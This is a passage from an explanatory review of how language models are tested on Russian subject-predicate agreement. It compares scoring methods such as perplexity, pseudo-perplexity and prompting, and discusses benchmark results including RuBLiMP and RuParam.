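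Scoring the whole sentence is particularly useful in Russian because the target may come before its controller. RuBLiMP includes *Na territorii kompleksa postroen Kongress-tsentr* 'A congress centre has been built on the grounds of the complex', in which the participle *postroen* 'built' (M.SG) precedes its subject. If the participle is the feminine *postroena*, the mismatch can lower the probability only of the masculine noun that follows. A test that compared only the probabilities of the two participles would miss this effect.

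Longer sentences usually have lower log-probabilities, since every token adds another negative number. Perplexity corrects for length by dividing by the number of tokens:

PPL(s) = exp(−log P(s) / n).

Lower perplexity is better. A perplexity of 50 means that the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 50 equally likely tokens at each step. Taktasheva and colleagues use perplexity for left-to-right models and count a pair as correct when the grammatical sentence has the lower perplexity.

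If both sentences have the same number of tokens, log-probability and perplexity always choose the same one. With different numbers of tokens they can disagree, as in this invented example:

| Sentence | Tokens | Log-probability | Average per token | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | −40 | −4.00 | 54.6 |
| B | 12 | −45 | −3.75 | 42.5 |

Sentence A is about 148 times as probable as sentence B, since exp(5) ≈ 148. But sentence B has the lower perplexity, because its two extra tokens each lower the total log probability by only 2.5, compared with an average of 4 per token in sentence A.

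A masked model needs a different formula, because it doesn't predict tokens in order. The usual method hides one token at a time, records the log-probability that the model gives to the correct token, and adds up the results. The sum is called the pseudo-log-likelihood. Pseudo-perplexity then corrects for length in the same way as perplexity:

PPPL(s) = exp(−[log P(x₁ | all other tokens) + … + log P(xₙ | all other tokens)] / n).

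Pseudo-perplexity is only a proxy for the probability of the sentence, since each prediction relies on words that the other predictions treat as unknown. Taktasheva and colleagues use it for ruBERT, ruRoBERTa and the other masked models. They can use it to compare the two sentences in a pair, but it is not on the same scale as a left-to-right model's perplexity.

### When one ending adds a token

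The two sentences in a RuBLiMP pair have the same number of words but may have different numbers of tokens. A Russian word can have a dozen or more forms with very different frequencies, and a frequent form may be a single token while a rarer one splits into two or three. Since an agreement test changes the form of a word, it often compares forms that split differently. The problem also occurs in English, but most models have single tokens for both *is* and *are* because these words are so common.

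Suppose a correct Russian sentence has 10 tokens and a log-probability of −40, and the wrong ending adds one token. The incorrect sentence then has the lower perplexity whenever its log-probability is above −44. The model could give the correct sentence 50 times the probability of the incorrect one and still fail the pair. If the correct ending adds the token instead, the model can pass the pair even when it gives the incorrect sentence a higher probability.

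Using the total log-probability doesn't remove the effect of how words are split into tokens. *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* (2025) finds that the same string of letters reliably gets a lower log-probability when it is split into two tokens instead of one. *Using Information Theory to Characterize Prosodic Typology* (2025) cites a finding that a word can be 2.7 times less probable when split in two. That is a difference of about 1 in log-probability, which would be enough to decide between two sentences with close scores.

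Results from Ukrainian, a close relative of Russian with a similar system of endings, suggest how much the choice of score matters. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (Babarytskyi, Babarytskyi and Savanevych, 2026) scored 1,444 minimal pairs with 19 left-to-right models, using both total log-probability and average log-probability per token, which ranks sentences exactly as perplexity does. Mean accuracy on subject-verb agreement was 95.1 per cent with the total and 88.6 per cent with the per-token average. For adjectives it was 86.9 and 82.2 per cent, and for nouns after numerals 84.5 and 83.9 per cent.

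Accuracy moved in the opposite direction on the pairs that tested the vocative, the form used to address someone. For example, Ukrainian speakers should call a man named Oleh *Olezhe*. The correct forms are on average about half a token longer than the incorrect ones. The models usually gave the incorrect form the higher score, but accuracy rose from 15.3 per cent with the total to 32.3 per cent with the average per token.

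If Russian behaves like Ukrainian, using perplexity may lower RuBLiMP scores for subject-predicate agreement by several points. This is uncertain, because the Ukrainian sentences are short and come from templates. The higher scores from total log-probability are not necessarily more accurate. Total log-probability tends to be lower for forms that split into more tokens, so a model can gain some of its score by rejecting wrong endings just because they are rare. Counting only pairs with equal numbers of tokens would avoid the problems with both measures, but it would leave fewer pairs.

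### A flaw in pseudo-perplexity

Masked models have another problem with words that are split into pieces. Kauf and Ivanova (2023), in *A Better Way to Do Masked Language Model Scoring*, give the example of *souvenir*, which BERT splits into *so*, *uven* and *ir*. The word may be hard to predict in *The traveler lost the souvenir*. But when the method hides only *so*, the model can still use *uven* and *ir*, and very few English words end that way. Each piece is easy to guess from the others, so the whole word gets far too high a score.

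In an agreement test, this can give a wrong form the higher score. Suppose the correct form of a Russian verb is one token, and the model gives it a probability of 0.02 when the verb is hidden. The wrong form is two tokens, a stem and an ending. The model gives the stem a probability of 0.6 when the ending is visible. When the stem is visible, it correctly gives the wrong ending a low probability, 0.1. The product is 0.06, three times the score of the correct form. Dividing the log-probability by the number of tokens, as pseudo-perplexity does, increases the wrong form's advantage.

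Kauf and Ivanova correct this by hiding the later tokens of the same word along with the one the model has to predict. In the invented example, the model would now predict the stem without seeing the ending. If it gave the stem a probability of 0.02, the wrong form would score 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.002, well below the correct one. Hiding the word's earlier tokens as well penalised split words too heavily.

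On BLiMP, the English benchmark on which RuBLiMP is modelled, the correction raised the scores of four masked models by only 0.2 to 1.3 points. *Using Information Theory to Characterize Prosodic Typology* notes that, in the multilingual models it used, English words were more often single tokens than words in the other languages. A correction for split words might therefore matter more in Russian. RuBLiMP's published scores for masked models use the original formula.

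Researchers have not settled on a replacement. *Dual-objective Language Models* (2025) also hides additional tokens, but its reason is that hiding only one may make split words score too low, whereas Kauf and Ivanova found that it makes them score too high. The paper computes results with one hidden token and with six and reports the better of the two for each task, which can raise the published score but never lower it.

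### Asking the model

All of these scores require the probabilities that a model assigns, which companies that offer chat assistants often withhold. OpenAI stopped providing arbitrary token probabilities for one of its models shortly before *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) was accepted. When these probabilities are unavailable, a researcher can still give the model both sentences and ask which one is correct.

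*RuParam* (Grashchenkov, Pasko and Nasyrova 2025) contains 11,336 pairs of Russian sentences, each with one correct sentence and one containing an error. Of these pairs, 8,039 come from official tests of Russian as a foreign language, in which the candidate fills a gap with one of three or four options. In one task, the candidate chooses the adjective in *Eto ochen' … zdanie* 'This is a very … building'. Since *zdanie* 'building' is neuter, the answer is *vysokoe* 'tall' (N.SG), and the wrong options are *vysokaja* (F.SG) and *vysokij* (M.SG). Pairing each wrong sentence with the correct one gives two pairs. Linguists made the other 3,297 pairs by taking sentences from collections of Russian text and introducing an error by hand, and a second expert checked each pair.

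Grashchenkov and colleagues asked each model, in Russian, which of two sentences is correct and told it to answer only "1" or "2". Some models tend to pick the first option, or the second, regardless of which sentence is correct. The researchers therefore presented each pair in both orders and counted it as correct only if the model chose the grammatical sentence both times. A model that always answers "1" therefore scores zero, while one that answers at random scores 25 per cent (½ × ½).

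The table gives results for six models. The second column of figures leaves out refusals to judge a pair, which some models gave on sensitive topics. These could include a news item about border guards and a tonne of heroin. A1 and C2 are the easiest and hardest levels of the language tests.

| Model | All pairs | Answered pairs | Level A1 | Level C2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GigaChat-2-Max | 97.85% | 97.92% | 98.69% | 89.71% |
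| YandexGPT 5 Pro | 95.98% | 97.61% | 98.69% | 89.22% |
| RuadaptQwen2.5-7B | 89.13% | 89.13% | 91.80% | 68.14% |
| T-lite-1.0 | 87.79% | 91.06% | 91.00% | 69.12% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 87.31% | 87.31% | 90.55% | 69.61% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 52.31% | 61.67% | 52.05% | 39.22% |

GigaChat and YandexGPT are large Russian commercial models. The three in the middle all derive from Qwen2.5, a multilingual model from 2024, and two of them had additional training on Russian. Mistral's training data was mostly English. It scored 52.31 per cent, which is twice the chance level, and part of its shortfall comes from the roughly 15 per cent of pairs it did not answer.

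Grashchenkov and colleagues include agreement of both adjectives and predicates in their data but don't report a separate accuracy for agreement. The evidence on agreement is indirect, since they list the ten categories that most often appear among the models' worst and none tests agreement. Those ten include special locative forms such as *v shkafu* 'in the closet', where the regular ending would give *v shkafe*, and the choice between *s* and *so* 'with', which depends on the sounds that follow.

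They also report that models do significantly better on agreement than on such variant forms. This surprised them, because the clue to the right preposition may be the next letter, while a controller may be many words away from its target. They attribute the difference to agreement depending mostly on one factor, the features of the controller, whereas choosing between variants can also require knowledge of the individual word and its sounds.

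One of the ten hard categories involves number, but it tests how number affects a sentence's meaning. *Nashi puti ne peresekalis'* 'Our paths did not cross' is fine. *Nash put' ne peresekalsja* 'Our path did not cross' is odd, because one path cannot cross by itself. The verb agrees with its subject in both sentences, so agreement alone gives a model no basis for preferring the first.

### Why prompted answers and probabilities differ

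GigaChat's 97.85 per cent is not directly comparable with the scores on RuBLiMP. The sentences and levels of chance differ, and Grashchenkov and colleagues use a stricter rule, counting a pair only if the model is right in both orders. A model that always answers half the pairs correctly and picks at random on the rest would score 75 per cent if each pair counted once, but 62.5 per cent under this rule. Converting between the two scores requires knowing how often the model changed its answer when the order changed. Without that information, Mistral's 52.31 per cent could correspond to anything from 52 to 76 per cent of individual answers being correct.

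Models may also have seen the language tests in training. Testing centres publish sample tests online, and RuParam doesn't filter for training data as RuBLiMP does. It has no human baseline either, to show how many of the pairs native speakers would get right under the same rule.

The tasks also differ. To answer a question about two sentences, a model has to follow the instruction, compare the sentences and report the result in the right format. Hu and Levy give the example of *The keys to the cabinet*. A researcher can measure the probabilities of *is* and *are* directly after these words, or quote the words to the model and ask which word is most likely to come next. The two results may differ.

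Hu and Levy compared measuring a model's probabilities directly with asking the model questions about sentences. They tested six models from the GPT-3 and Flan-T5 families, now several generations old, on English. Direct measurement nearly always gave the better result. The less a question resembled word prediction, the less the answers correlated with the probabilities. The models also did better when given both sentences of a pair than when given only one. Hu and Levy conclude that a wrong answer does not prove that the model lacks the grammatical knowledge.

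The Ukrainian study repeated the comparison with newer models and found that many could not do the prompted task at all. Babarytskyi and colleagues asked about every pair in both orders and recorded how often a model chose the same sentence both times. Choosing at random would give about 50 per cent, but ten of the 19 models did so for fewer than 5 per cent of pairs because they were in effect always giving the same letter. The 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 without chat training chose the same sentence for only 19 per cent of pairs, yet its prompted accuracy was 84.6 per cent, the third highest in the study. The scoring averaged the model's preference over the two orders, so a small preference for the right sentence could decide the average even when the model's answer depended on position. Under RuParam's rule, the same model could not have scored above 19 per cent.

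Chat training (further training to follow instructions) made more difference than model size. Only four models chose the same sentence in more than 60 per cent of pairs regardless of the order in which the two sentences were presented, and all four had received chat training. For three of them, accuracy when prompted and accuracy by log-probability did not differ significantly. For the fourth, a smaller Gemma 3, only log-probability gave the right answer on 10.4 per cent of pairs, and only prompting did on 6.9 per cent. A model with additional Ukrainian training, just below the 60 per cent mark, was more accurate when prompted (98.6 per cent) than by log-probability (88.6 per cent). So the advantage of probabilities that Hu and Levy found in 2023 is small, absent or reversed in models that can handle the question.

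In *Explain-then-Process*, Scheinberg, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) prompted GPT-4o, a model from 2024, to choose between the sentences in RuBLiMP's pairs, and it was nearly perfect on many of the sets. They then took 50 pairs from each of the hardest sets and added a short explanation of the relevant rule to the prompt. With this help, GPT-4o scored 96.7 per cent on subject-predicate agreement and 93.3 per cent on relative-pronoun agreement. The older GPT-3.5 scored 83.8 and 88.7 per cent. The researchers averaged scores over different orders of the two sentences, so a model that always gave the same letter would score about 50 per cent, compared with zero on RuParam.

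Chat training also affects the probabilities. Babarytskyi and colleagues tested six models with and without it, and five were less accurate by log-probability after the training. On subject-verb agreement, the smallest Llama 3.2 model's accuracy fell from 91.7 to 79.0 per cent. A chat model's low score by this measure may therefore reflect its chat training, even if the original model had learned the agreement rule well.

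## Do models make the predicate agree with its subject in Russian?

Most of the models that Taktasheva and colleagues tested usually preferred sentences in which the predicate agrees with its subject. With ordinary nominative subjects, the strongest model, ruGPT-3.5-13B, preferred the grammatical sentence in 96.0 per cent of pairs for number, 90.9 per cent for gender and 94.6 per cent for person. People scored 98, 98 and 100 per cent on samples from the same sets. All 25 models date from 2024 or earlier, so the results don't cover newer models.

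RuBLiMP has nine sets on agreement between predicates and their subjects, not counting two with attractors. Each of the nine sets covers one feature (number, gender or person) and one type of subject (nominative, genitive or clausal). The table gives a pair for each type of subject.

| Subject | Grammatical sentence | Wrong form | Features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominative | *Na territorii kompleksa postroen Kongress-tsentr* 'A congress centre has been built on the grounds of the complex' | *postroena* (F.SG) | *Kongress-tsentr* is M.SG.NOM, and *postroen* 'built' is M.SG |
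| Genitive | *Predposylok dlja muzykal'noj kar'ery v ee sem'e ne bylo* 'There were no preconditions for a musical career in her family' | *byli* (PL) | *predposylok* 'preconditions' is PL.GEN, and *bylo* 'was' is N.SG by default |
| Clausal | *Dlja bol'shikh programm prikhodilos' ispol'zovat' overlei* 'For large programs it was necessary to use overlays' | *prikhodilis'* (PL) | the clause *ispol'zovat' overlei* has no number or gender, and *prikhodilos'* 'was necessary' is N.SG by default |

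The next table gives the accuracy of five models. RuRoBERTa is a Russian masked model. The other four are left-to-right models, of which only ruGPT-large was built mainly for Russian.

| Subject | Feature | ruRoBERTa | ruGPT-large | mGPT-1.3B | Mistral-7B | Bloom-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominative | number | 95.4% | 92.2% | 88.6% | 90.4% | 85.0% |
| Nominative | gender | 88.4% | 84.0% | 82.0% | 90.0% | 74.9% |
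| Nominative | person | 93.4% | 87.1% | 74.2% | 87.3% | 91.1% |
| Genitive | number | 96.0% | 96.7% | 95.5% | 95.8% | 91.7% |
| Genitive | gender | 97.0% | 96.8% | 98.1% | 96.6% | 94.1% |
| Genitive | person | 92.6% | 93.1% | 82.7% | 97.0% | 94.8% |
| Clausal | number | 89.8% | 91.9% | 94.6% | 96.9% | 95.0% |
| Clausal | gender | 94.0% | 94.6% | 87.6% | 96.7% | 94.7% |
| Clausal | person | 94.1% | 91.1% | 92.6% | 97.2% | 97.7% |

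Three of the 25 models scored close to chance or below it. Two of them, RemBERT and mDeBERTa, did little better on English, so their low scores aren't evidence of a problem specific to Russian. The third, XGLM-1.7B, averaged 44 per cent on RuBLiMP's subject-predicate sets but 82 per cent on the Russian part of CLAMS, an older benchmark of template sentences. Taktasheva and colleagues checked 50 of the Russian CLAMS pairs by hand and found only 60 per cent plausible. Even so, a model that had not learned Russian agreement could hardly score 82 per cent on CLAMS, so a technical problem with the scoring seems a more likely cause of the low RuBLiMP score. The comparisons below exclude these three models.

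### Why default agreement is easier

Choosing the predicate's form requires less information about a genitive subject than about a nominative one. To choose *postroen* over *postroena*, a model has to identify *Kongress-tsentr* as the subject and match the participle to its masculine gender. It can choose *bylo* over *byli* just by detecting a negated sentence with a genitive subject, because the predicate is then neuter singular whatever the noun's gender or number.

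To pass some of the genitive pairs, a model may only need to prefer *ne bylo* 'there was not', a very common phrase, to *ne byli*. A model that always did so would pass every pair in which those are the two choices, but it would fail on *Deti ne byli v shkole* 'The children were not at school', where the subject is nominative and the verb has to be plural. The genitive sets contain no such sentences, so they cannot show whether a model uses the default form only where it is required.

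The scores fit this account. On gender, mGPT-1.3B got 98.1 per cent of pairs right with genitive subjects and 82.0 per cent with nominative subjects, so its error rate was over nine times as high when the predicate had to match the subject's gender. On number, 21 of the 22 models did better with genitive subjects than with nominative ones.

Bloom's results also suggest that the default sets are not very demanding, since the model did well on them after training on apparently very little Russian. *Assessing the Agreement Competence of Large Language Models* (Táboas García and Wanner, 2025) gives the share of Russian in Bloom's training data as zero. Yet Bloom-7B scored between 91.7 and 97.7 per cent on all six default sets, but only 74.9 per cent on gender with nominative subjects. The paper attributes Bloom's fair results in languages missing from its training data to their similarity to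 languages it was trained on. However, a model cannot learn from French or Spanish that *bylo* is the neuter form, so some stray Russian text probably reached the training data as well.

Clausal subjects are harder for some models. RuRoBERTa was right on 89.8 per cent of the number pairs with a clausal subject, against 95.4 per cent with a nominative one. For SambaLingo, a model adapted to Russian, the figures were 73.5 and 86.6 per cent. Syncretism may be part of the reason. In the sentence about large programs, *overlei* 'overlays' is the object of *ispol'zovat'* 'use', but its accusative plural is identical to its nominative plural. A model that took it for the subject would prefer the plural verb. Comparing pairs that contain such a noun with pairs that don't would test this explanation.

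### Why gender is harder than number

With nominative subjects, 20 of the 22 models did worse on gender than on number. The gap was about 8 points for ruGPT-large and 5 for ruGPT-3.5-13B. The two exceptions were versions of Llama, and their differences were small. Gender was the hardest feature for all seven models in the ruBERT, ruRoBERTa and ruGPT families, but nine other models, nearly all multilingual, did worst on person.

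Taktasheva and colleagues do not explain the gap between gender and number, and the likely causes are untested. One likely cause is that a noun's ending usually shows its number but often does not show its gender. A model can recognise that a noun is plural from an ending such as *-ami*, even if the noun is rare in its training data, but it has to infer the gender of a noun like *den'* 'day' from the words that agree with it. Those words show gender less often than number, because the only verb forms that mark gender are the singular forms of the past tense and the conditional.

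The filter for training data may widen the gap if it selects sentences with rare vocabulary, because a model is least likely to have learned the gender of rare nouns. If so, errors should cluster on rare nouns and on nouns ending in a soft sign. Anyone could check this with the published pairs.

Word order is a less convincing explanation for the gap between number and gender. Predicates that precede their subjects should be harder only for left-to-right models, but the masked models show the gap too. The larger ruBERT scored 92.7 per cent on number and 83.6 on gender. Unfamiliarity with gendered verb forms in general can't be the main cause either, because the same model scored 97.4 per cent on gender with genitive subjects. The models seem to have trouble linking a particular noun to its gender.

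The wrong forms in the person sets are first- or second-person verbs such as *rabotaju* 'I work', which are much less common in encyclopedias and news than third-person verbs. A model could reject many of them because they are rare. That would help explain why Bloom, which was trained on hardly any Russian, scored 91.1 per cent on person with nominative subjects. It would not explain why mGPT-1.3B, which was trained on Russian, scored only 74.2 per cent.

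### Training a model to judge agreement

RuBLiMP measures what models learned from predicting text. Studenikina (2022), in *Evaluation of neural models' linguistic competence*, instead trained five masked models to classify single sentences as grammatical or not. She generated 700 Russian sentences and varied whether the subject and the verb were singular or plural. *Student rassuzhdal* 'The student was reasoning' and *Studenty rassuzhdali* 'The students were reasoning' are grammatical, while *Student rassuzhdali* and *Studenty rassuzhdal* are not. The sentences had seven structures, from this simple one to subjects with relative clauses. She trained each model on 80 per cent of the sentences, checked its progress during training on another 10 per cent, and tested it on the last 10 per cent.

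Half the sentences contained animate nouns and half inanimate ones. In *Okhrannikov znal student* 'The student knew the guards', the accusative *okhrannikov* cannot be the subject. In *Rasskazy znal student* 'The student knew the stories', *rasskazy* could be nominative or accusative, so its form does not rule it out as the subject. Studenikina therefore expected more errors with inanimate nouns.

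| Model | All test sentences | Animate nouns | Inanimate nouns |
|---|---|---|---|
| ruBERT | 98.6% | 100% | 97.1% |
| Multilingual BERT | 98.6% | 100% | 97.1% |
| Slavic BERT | 97.1% | 100% | 94.3% |
| Russian RoBERTa | 77.1% | 80.0% | 74.3% |
| XLM-RoBERTa | 57.1% | 62.9% | 51.4% |

Every model did worse with inanimate nouns, as she predicted. But a tenth of 700 sentences is 70, so a score of 98.6 per cent is a single error. The whole effect of animacy in ruBERT comes from one sentence, and in Slavic BERT from two. Across the five models there were 20 errors with animate nouns and 30 with inanimate ones. The difference is suggestive but could easily be due to chance.

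The results for the seven structures are even less reliable, because each was tested on only ten sentences. XLM-RoBERTa got three out of ten right on the simplest structure and eight out of ten on sentences with relative clauses. Grammatical difficulty can't explain this pattern, which more likely reflects training that failed on so few examples. In Taktasheva and colleagues' experiment, two versions of XLM-R with no training in judging sentences chose the correct grammatical number in 87.7 and 89.3 per cent of pairs with nominative subjects.

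The BERT model was trained on 560 labelled examples built from the same templates as the test sentences. Its near-perfect accuracy therefore shows that it can learn number agreement in these seven structures from that many examples, but not how much of this it had already learned before that training.

### Results for newer models

Táboas García and Wanner tested models released up to 2025 on their own sentence pairs. A linguist wrote the Russian sentences by hand, and they fall into ten groups. Four groups test agreement in the predicate, including past-tense verbs (*Voda povredila posevy* 'The water damaged the crops', where *voda* and *povredila* are F.SG), present and future verbs (*Ja chitaju knigu* 'I am reading a book') and adjectives after verbs like 'seem' (*Kvartira kazhetsja pustoj* 'The flat seems empty', where *kvartira* and *pustoj* are F.SG). The other six test agreement inside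 noun phrases.

Their score takes account of how strongly a model prefers the correct form. For each wrong form, they compute

p(correct form) / [p(correct form) + p(wrong form)]

and then average over the wrong forms. Suppose a model gives *povredila* a probability of 0.030 and masculine *povredil* 0.028. The score is 0.52. If *povredil* gets only 0.001, the score is 0.97. An ordinary test of accuracy would treat the two cases alike.

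Averaged over all the Russian sentences, Salamandra-7B, a multilingual model from 2025, scored 0.917, and the small version of ruGPT-3 scored 0.916 with about a sixtieth of the parameters. RuRoBERTa scored 0.908, LLaMA-3.2-1B 0.862 and Bloom-7B 0.785. A model that chose correctly every time could still score well below 1, because these scores are not accuracies. They also mix predicates with noun phrases, so they are not comparable with the RuBLiMP scores. They still suggest that a small model trained mainly on Russian can match a much larger multilingual one on basic agreement.

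None of these models is close to the best available today. GPT-4o, from 2024, was already nearly perfect on many of RuBLiMP's sets in Scheinberg and colleagues' experiment.

### When Russian allows more than one form

All these tests count one form as right and the other as wrong, which is fair for most Russian sentences. Corbett describes the agreement systems of Slavonic languages as close to canonical, meaning that controllers take consistent agreement and targets mark it openly. But some common kinds of subject allow either form.

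Nouns for professions are the best-known case. *Vrach* 'doctor' is grammatically masculine. When the doctor is a woman, a Russian speaker can say *vrach prishel* 'the doctor came', with a masculine verb that matches the noun, or use semantic agreement and say *vrach prishla*, with a feminine verb that matches the person.

The choice depends on which word has to agree. Corbett's agreement hierarchy puts targets in four positions:

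attributive modifier → predicate → relative pronoun → personal pronoun

Semantic agreement is at least as likely at each position as at the one to its left. English *committee* follows the same order. Many British speakers accept *this committee have decided*, with a plural verb, but nobody says *these committee*. In Russian, many speakers find *novyj vrach prishla* 'the new doctor came' natural, with a masculine adjective and a feminine verb. Fewer accept *novaja vrach prishla*, where the adjective is feminine too. The reverse mixture, *novaja vrach prishel*, is unacceptable because it has semantic agreement on the adjective but grammatical agreement on the verb.

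Coordinated subjects, two or more nouns joined by a word such as *i* 'and', raise a different problem because the verb can be plural, to cover the whole group, or match just one of the nouns (a conjunct). *Interaction between acceptability and probability* (Studenikina 2024) reviews what linguists have said about the choice. A verb before the subject can easily be singular, so 'both the actor and the woman disappeared' can be either plural *ischezli i akter, i zhenshchina* or singular *ischez i akter, i zhenshchina*. When the verb comes after the subject, linguists generally accept only plural *ischezli*. But the feminine singular *rosla* is possible in *Belena i krapiva rosla pod oknami* 'Henbane and nettles grew under the windows', because both nouns are feminine singular. If the second noun is masculine *bur'jan* 'weeds', the verb has to be plural *rosli*.

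When a coordinated subject includes a pronoun, the verb's person matters too. According to grammar books, *ja i on* 'he and I' takes a first-person plural verb, as in *Ja i on pridem* 'He and I will come'. When the verb comes first, speakers may match it to the nearest conjunct instead.

Coordinated subjects can allow semantic agreement because no single noun determines the verb's features. Studenikina (2023), in *Agreement hierarchy in Russian coordinated noun phrases*, explains that semantic agreement is possible when a controller's features are not definite, and that predicates allow it more readily than attributive modifiers do.

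Subjects with a quantity word, such as *para parnej* 'a couple of guys', can also take either a singular or a plural verb. *Para* is a feminine singular noun, but it refers to more than one person. Aksenova (2021), in *Subject-verb Agreement in Constructions with Quantifiers in Russian*, counted singular and plural verbs in 858 sentences from two large collections of Russian text.

| Quantity word | Sentences | Plural verb |
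|---|---|---|
| *dvoe* 'two' (as a group) | 145 | 92.4% |
| *troe* 'three' (as a group) | 151 | 92.1% |
| *desjatok* 'ten or so' | 81 | 28.4% |
| *tysjacha* 'thousand' | 88 | 21.6% |
| *million* 'million' | 65 | 20.0% |
| *para* 'couple' | 164 | 11.6% |
| *trojka* 'threesome' | 99 | 9.1% |
| *milliard* 'billion' | 22 | 9.1% |
| *sotnja* 'hundred' | 43 | 7.0% |

The percentages for the last few words are based on very few plurals, only two for *milliard*. Still, *dvoe* and *troe* clearly differ from the rest, and quantity doesn't explain the difference, since *troe* and *trojka* both refer to three.

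Word order and animacy affect whether the verb is singular or plural. With *dvoe* and *troe*, every singular verb came before its subject. For the other seven words, in Aksenova's statistical model, the odds of a plural verb are about 3.5 times as high when the subject comes first, and the odds of a singular verb are about 2.5 times as high when the things counted are inanimate. These factors leave most of the variation unexplained. With *trojka*, the predicate can still be singular or plural, as in *Vo vsem byla vinovata eta trojka lgunov* 'This threesome of liars was to blame for everything', with the feminine singular *byla vinovata*, and *Trojka rebjat kontuzheny* 'Three of the guys are concussed', with the plural *kontuzheny*.

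### Profession nouns in masked models

In the Stuttgart thesis *Semantic agreement and the agreement hierarchy in large language models of Russian*, Kuryanov (2024) tested how masked models handle nouns like *vrach*. He used challenge sets, groups of sentences that each isolate one aspect of mixed agreement. Some sets cover combinations that Russian grammar excludes, and others cover how often speakers choose semantic agreement where the grammar permits both kinds.

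All the models handled the restrictions. They were less consistent on preferences, and some came closer than others to what people write. So it seems easier for a masked model to learn which combinations are impossible than how common the possible ones are. This is a little surprising, because a model learns from frequencies, and one might expect it to reproduce them first. Perhaps it sees too few relevant sentences, since most texts about doctors don't have a woman doctor as the subject of a past-tense verb.

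Kuryanov also found signs that gender bias associated with the nouns influenced the models' choices, which makes the results on preferences harder to interpret. In *Vrach prishla*, only the verb shows that the doctor is a woman. A model may give *prishla* a low probability because it disfavors semantic agreement, or because it associates doctors with men, which has nothing to do with syntax. A test could separate the two by indicating the person's sex earlier in the sentence, for instance with a woman's name, and comparing professions associated with men and with women. If the preference for a masculine verb still varied with the profession, bias would be the likelier cause.

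### Coordinated subjects: people and ruBERT

Studenikina's 2024 study compares a model with native speakers in more detail. It uses data from experiments by members of the Moscow Experimental Syntax Group, in which 75 to 126 people rated sentences on a scale from 1 to 7. The combined data contain 1,404 sentences with coordinated subjects and 256 control sentences, which were either grammatical or had an obvious mistake in agreement or government.

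She computed the probability of each sentence with the base version of ruBERT, without extra training for the task. She used a masked model because a left-to-right model has to predict a verb without its subject when the verb comes first. Scoring the whole sentence, as RuBLiMP does, would have avoided much of that difficulty.

The study tries five ways of turning token probabilities into a sentence score. One is the plain log-probability, which for a masked model is the pseudo-log-likelihood. Another, called SLOR, corrects for both word frequency and length:

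SLOR(s) = [log P(s) − log Pᵤ(s)] / |s|

Here P(s) is the model's probability for sentence s, and |s| is the sentence's length. Pᵤ(s) is the probability of s if its words were independent, found by multiplying their relative frequencies in a large collection of text. The correction keeps a sentence from scoring badly just because it contains rare words.

Studenikina then calculated the correlation between each score and the average ratings, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 is none.

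| Sentences | Log-probability | SLOR |
|---|---|---|
| Controls, with one correct form | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Coordinated subjects, with a choice of forms | 0.27 | 0.45 |

She concludes that the model predicts agreement less well when speakers have a choice. However, the size of the difference depends heavily on the score, and with SLOR it nearly disappears. The control sentences also have an advantage. They are either faultless or plainly wrong, so their ratings should lie towards the ends of the scale, which makes a high correlation easier to get than with ratings spread over the middle. Some controls contain errors of government, which further weakens the comparison.

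A more informative analysis looks at which factors affected people and which affected the model.

| Factor | Effect on people's ratings | Effect on ruBERT's scores |
|---|---|---|
| Verb before the subject | singular verb becomes more acceptable | singular verb becomes more probable |
| Conjuncts of the same gender | singular verb becomes more acceptable | no significant effect |
| Animate or inanimate conjuncts | no significant effect | no significant effect |
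| Verb that relates the conjuncts to each other, such as 'merge' | no significant effect | no significant effect |

RuBERT had therefore learned that word order affects the verb's number. It showed no sign of having learned that two feminine nouns allow a feminine singular verb more readily than a feminine noun and a masculine noun do. The human result for animacy is surprising, since linguists had reported that animacy matters.

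ruBERT only partly matched people's judgments when the subject was two joined pronouns. For *Ja i ty stroim krepost' iz snega* 'You and I are building a snow fort', people preferred the first-person plural *stroim*, and ruBERT gave it a high probability. But ruBERT did not significantly distinguish it from the third-person plural *strojat*, which people rated clearly lower. When the verb came first, people accepted agreement with the nearer pronoun, so they found *stroju* 'I build' better before *ja i ty* than before *ty i ja*. The order of the pronouns had no significant effect on ruBERT.

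The study compares 64 pairs of conditions. People's ratings differed significantly in 45 of them, and ruBERT's SLOR scores reflected only 11 of those differences. In 17 of the 19 pairs where people's ratings showed no significant difference, the model's scores showed none either.

Those 34 misses probably overstate what ruBERT failed to learn. A sentence's probability depends mostly on its words, so scores vary widely within each condition. Studenikina describes an analysis of variance on the scores and doesn't mention comparing each sentence with its own variant, as a minimal-pair test does. Without that comparison, differences in vocabulary can hide a small but consistent preference for one verb form. In a study of Russian that she cites, Mikhailov and colleagues used a threshold on ruGPT-3's probabilities to separate acceptable from unacceptable sentences and were right only 55.8 per cent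 of the time, though ruGPT models do well when the two sentences of a pair are compared directly. Repeating the analysis on matched sentences would show how many of the 34 differences ruBERT really missed.

Studenikina's conclusion that ruBERT can't model this kind of agreement without further training may still be right, but it applies to only one fairly small masked model. Newer ones may have learned more.

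### What a right-or-wrong test misses

In the rating experiments, people objected to a singular verb much more in one sentence than in another. They gave *Zemlja i nebo razmyvajutsja na dalekom gorizonte* 'Earth and sky blur on the far horizon', which has a plural verb, an average of 5.64 out of 7, and the version with the singular *razmyvaetsja* 5.00. In a similar sentence with the verb 'meet', the plural *skhodjatsja* got 6.20 and the singular *skhoditsja* 3.20, not far above the 2.79 for a control sentence with an obvious case error. A minimal-pair test would mark both singular verbs as wrong and would penalize a model that slightly preferred *razmyvaetsja* as much as one that strongly preferred *skhoditsja*.

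Grammars that divide sentences into correct and incorrect have the same problem. Gerasimova points out that they either derive a single form, which rules out variation, or allow several without limiting when each occurs. With graded judgements, researchers can rank the forms.

Benchmarks can avoid the problem by leaving out constructions that allow more than one form, as RuBLiMP does for the gender of predicates with profession nouns. Its published rules mention no such exclusion for number with coordinated subjects. They require the original subject and predicate to agree, which should remove most plural verbs with singular conjuncts. But a sentence like *Ischez akter i zhenshchina* 'The actor and the woman disappeared' could pass that check, since singular *ischez* matches *akter*. Changing the verb to plural *ischezli* would produce a second correct sentence, and a model that preferred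 it would be marked wrong. Such pairs must be uncommon, because the linguistics students accepted 96 per cent of the sample from that set.

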